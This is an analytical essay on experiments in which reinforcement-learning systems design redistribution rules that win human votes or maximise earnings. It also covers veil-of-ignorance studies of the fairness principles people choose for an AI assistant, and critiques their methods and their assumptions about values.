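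To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier experiments, and added a formula for how these simulated players would vote. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from them. Real people then played ten rounds under the machine's rule and ten under a rival rule, without knowing who or what had designed either, and voted for the one they preferred. A rule's share of the group's votes was its chance of governing a final paid game, so players had no reason to vote strategically.

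| Rival | Votes for the machine's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore helped those who started with little and penalised free-riders, whether rich or poor. The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

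The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. The machine therefore needed data on how people play, but only to predict how they would respond to a rule, because its objective was to win votes.

### What the votes express

A vote on a rule may be another choice about money rather than a judgement of the rule. The simulated voters follow the logit rule with a λ (noise) of about 0.7. The formula scores each rule by the voter's total payout from the fund divided by the coins she starts each round with, and does not include other people's payouts. Koster and colleagues chose it because payouts relative to a player's starting coins had best predicted votes in pilot experiments. In the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic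 AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), they report that adding inequality or other players' payouts to their statistical model of real votes made it fit less well.

Koster and colleagues also asked players several questions about the two rules. The best predictor of a player's vote, by far, was which rule she thought would make her do better. They conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

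The formula also helps to explain why the winning rule favours poorer players. Suppose a voter is undecided between two rules, and one of them is then changed to pay her one more coin over the whole game. Her probability of voting for that rule rises from 50% to 67% if she starts each round with 2 coins, but only to 53% if she starts with 10. To win votes, a machine should therefore give the coin to the poorer voter, as long as the rich player keeps contributing. So the fact that the rule favours poorer players does not show that voters cared about them.

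Some evidence suggests that players voted on more than self-interest. They were also more likely to vote for the rule they considered fairer, and the machine's rule won more votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules than payouts and contributions could explain. A designer who wants people's judgements of fairness could train a machine on players' answers about which rule was fairer instead of on their votes. But no money depended on those answers, so they wouldn't provide evidence that people are willing to pay for what they call fair.

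Even self-interested votes can reveal something that play does not. To judge a rule by her own earnings, a player has to consider how everyone behaves under it, while in a single round she can take the others' contributions as given. Two thirds of voters preferred a rule that penalises free-riding to one under which contributions fell, and many of them had probably held back their own coins.

The more serious problem is that a majority can vote itself money at a minority's expense. If four players can divide 12 coins as 3 each or as 4, 4, 4 and 0, self-interested voters will choose the second split by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that it is less acute in their game because, as in most societies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They also suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the machine's objective, much as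 laws do.

The first answer applies only when the majority is also the group that needs help. The second may well work, but someone would have to choose the protections, and a majority might not vote for them. The rich player in the game could protect himself by withholding his coins, which a minority with nothing to contribute could not do.

The rule players preferred also depended on how unequal they were. According to the vote counts in the preprint, when three players had only 2 coins each, 44% voted for the machine's rule over the liberal egalitarian one. A designer who saw only the overall vote of 54.5% for the machine's rule would install a rule that most players in the most unequal games had voted against.

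### Total earnings instead of votes

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later trained a machine to maximise the players' total earnings instead of winning votes. The game starts with a pool of 200 units, from which the machine gives some to each of four players. They keep what they like and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool cannot exceed 200 units, and if it runs out, the game ends early.

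Simple rules did badly. When the players received equal shares, they returned too little, and all four were still active after 40 rounds in only 5% of games. When they received shares in proportion to what they had last returned, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still active.

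The machine's rule produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule. It reduced inequality from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone earns the same. It typically gave nothing for one to five rounds to players who had returned nothing, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), gives the details. If the pool contains R units, the rule divides a fraction w of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

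w = (R/200)²²

With 180 units in the pool, w is about 0.10, so the division is nearly proportional. With 190 units it is 0.32, and with a full pool it is 1, so everyone gets the same. In a direct comparison, a retrained version of the machine produced higher total earnings than this simple rule, but less equal ones. Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They considered it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and said they would rather play under it again.

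The best argument for asking people what they think of the rules is that a designer who looked only at total earnings would have installed the rule that players liked less. However, the players had received a clear explanation of the simple rule, so they may have preferred it because they understood it, not because of how it divided the money. Explaining both rules equally well would help separate these reasons, but the machine's rule is hard to explain.

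Researchers can also choose the objective without asking anyone. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. This objective ranks a total income of 80 with an equality score of 0.8 (a product of 64) above a total income of 100 with a score of 0.6 (a product of 60). Human players might disagree with that ranking, but simulated workers can't judge it.

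Work on learned rules has since moved to more complicated games. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a machine can sustain cooperation when players exchange resources only with their neighbours. Its research questions concern cooperation, sustainability and inequality, which the researchers chose as aims.

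### Choosing without knowing one's position

One way to reduce the influence of self-interest is to have people choose before they know what would benefit them. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. Since nobody could knowingly favour their own position, he thought the principles they agreed on would be fair. He argued that people would give priority to the worst-off, because any of them might turn out to be among the worst-off themselves.

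Harsanyi, who wanted to disregard malicious preferences, used a similar device but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose whatever is best on average.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant. Four players harvest trees from fields with different numbers of trees. The assistant can either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which means helping in the richer fields. The numbers in this table are invented.

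| | Worst field | Second-worst field | Second-best field | Best field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Help the worst-off | 9 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 17 |
| Collect the most trees | 5 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 20 |

Rawls's argument favours helping the worst-off, because the worst outcome is then 9 trees instead of 5. Harsanyi's argument could favour it too, even though the average is then 17 trees instead of 20. Harsanyi was concerned with how good the outcomes are for people, and an extra tree may matter more to someone who has few. If each doubling of the harvest were equally valuable to everyone, helping the worst-off would be better for people on average. A participant who chooses to help the worst-off could therefore be following either argument.

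Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose a principle, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing their field. The other three players were computer programs, although participants in four of the studies believed they were playing with people.

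Most participants behind the veil chose the principle of helping the worst-off. In the second study, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high as those of participants who knew their field. If half of the informed group had chosen it, for example, 72% would have done so behind the veil. The odds ratio was 9.3 in the much smaller first study and 2.2 in the third, where participants moved a figure around the screen to harvest trees.

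After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues assigned participants to a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their principle but would now do better under the other one. In the second study, the percentages who kept their original principle were as follows.

| Original principle | Chose behind the veil | Knew their field |
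|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off (now in a rich field) | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees (now in a poor field) | 29% | 33% |

The difference between 66% and 30% is large, but the veil may not have changed anyone's values. The people in the 30% group knew they were in a poor field when they chose the principle that would help them. Many presumably chose it to get more trees, and had no reason to keep it in a rich field. Behind the veil, people could not choose for that reason, so those who chose to help the worst-off were more likely to believe in the principle. The veil still helps a designer who wants principles that people will keep, but the second round was hypothetical, and some people might have given up the principle if it had cost them real money.

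Weidinger and colleagues argue that concern for fairness drives these choices more than fear of a bad outcome. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call the choice fair whatever her reason was.

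In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs. Those behind the veil were still more likely than the informed group to choose to help the worst-off. A program gains nothing from extra trees, so these participants may have been protecting themselves against a poor field, or following a habit, as people may do when they contribute to computers in a public-goods game. But they were not significantly more likely to keep their choice afterwards, which fits the view that people keep it out of concern for others. With 213 participants, the study could easily have missed such a difference.

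### What the veil decides in advance

The veil makes people impartial by preventing them from favouring themselves, so a designer who uses it has already decided that a person's position should not influence the principle. Most people would probably accept this for an assistant that four strangers share, but the participants did not make that decision. Someone who thinks a harvester deserves whatever her field produces might object to hiding who has which field. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence of this kind can inform a debate about values but cannot settle it, for the same reason that facts about play cannot.

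The experiment also hid much less from participants than Rawls proposed. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, the people in his thought experiment do not know their race, gender, education, abilities or psychological dispositions. Weidinger and colleagues' participants knew all of this about themselves and did not know only which field was theirs, so a participant who enjoyed gambling could still take that into account.

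The result also depends on who is behind the veil. If only the owners of two competing shops chose a pricing rule there, they would choose the cartel's price, which is also what the Kantian formula gives when it leaves out the customers. The designer therefore has to decide whose interests count before anyone chooses a rule.

The available options matter too. Participants could choose only between two principles, so nobody could choose to help everyone equally. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people preferred a mixed principle that guarantees a minimum for the worst-off and otherwise maximises the total. They suggest offering such a principle in future studies.

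In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the harvests under "Principle A" and "Principle B", without the descriptions. The veil had no significant effect on their choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words to reason about it morally. Participants may also have inferred from the phrase "most disadvantaged" which answer would look decent. A designer should therefore test several descriptions of the same principle before treating people's choices as support for it.

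### Other people and other tasks

Asking for opinions does not remove the problem of narrow samples. Koster and colleagues recruited participants for the voting experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States, and Weidinger and colleagues recruited only in the United Kingdom. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), Weidinger's team say they would like to see whether the results hold across many regions and cultures. They are somewhat encouraged by earlier veil experiments on other subjects, which gave fairly similar results in different countries.

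Google DeepMind (2023) presents the veil as a way to choose principles when people disagree about values. Participants' political views had little influence on their choices, accounting for at most 2.5% of the variation in the first study, and this is a good sign for that purpose. But British liberals and conservatives who agree about harvesting trees may still disagree about other uses of AI, and people in other countries may disagree with both.

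Even a principle that everyone accepted for the harvest might not suit another task. The assistant in the game belongs to nobody, and Weidinger and colleagues say people might choose differently if one of the players owned it. A farmer who paid for the assistant could reasonably expect it to work in her own field, even if she thought a public assistant should help the poorest farmer first. The researchers also suggest testing uses in healthcare, education and manufacturing.

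*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls's principles apply to the main institutions of a society, not to every decision, and that they require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity as well as helping the worst-off. Scholars disagree about whether those institutions include private companies. If they do not, a company cannot justify its assistant's objective simply by citing Rawls. Even if they do, the company also has to consider how the assistant affects people's liberties and opportunities, which a choice between two ways of collecting trees does not test.
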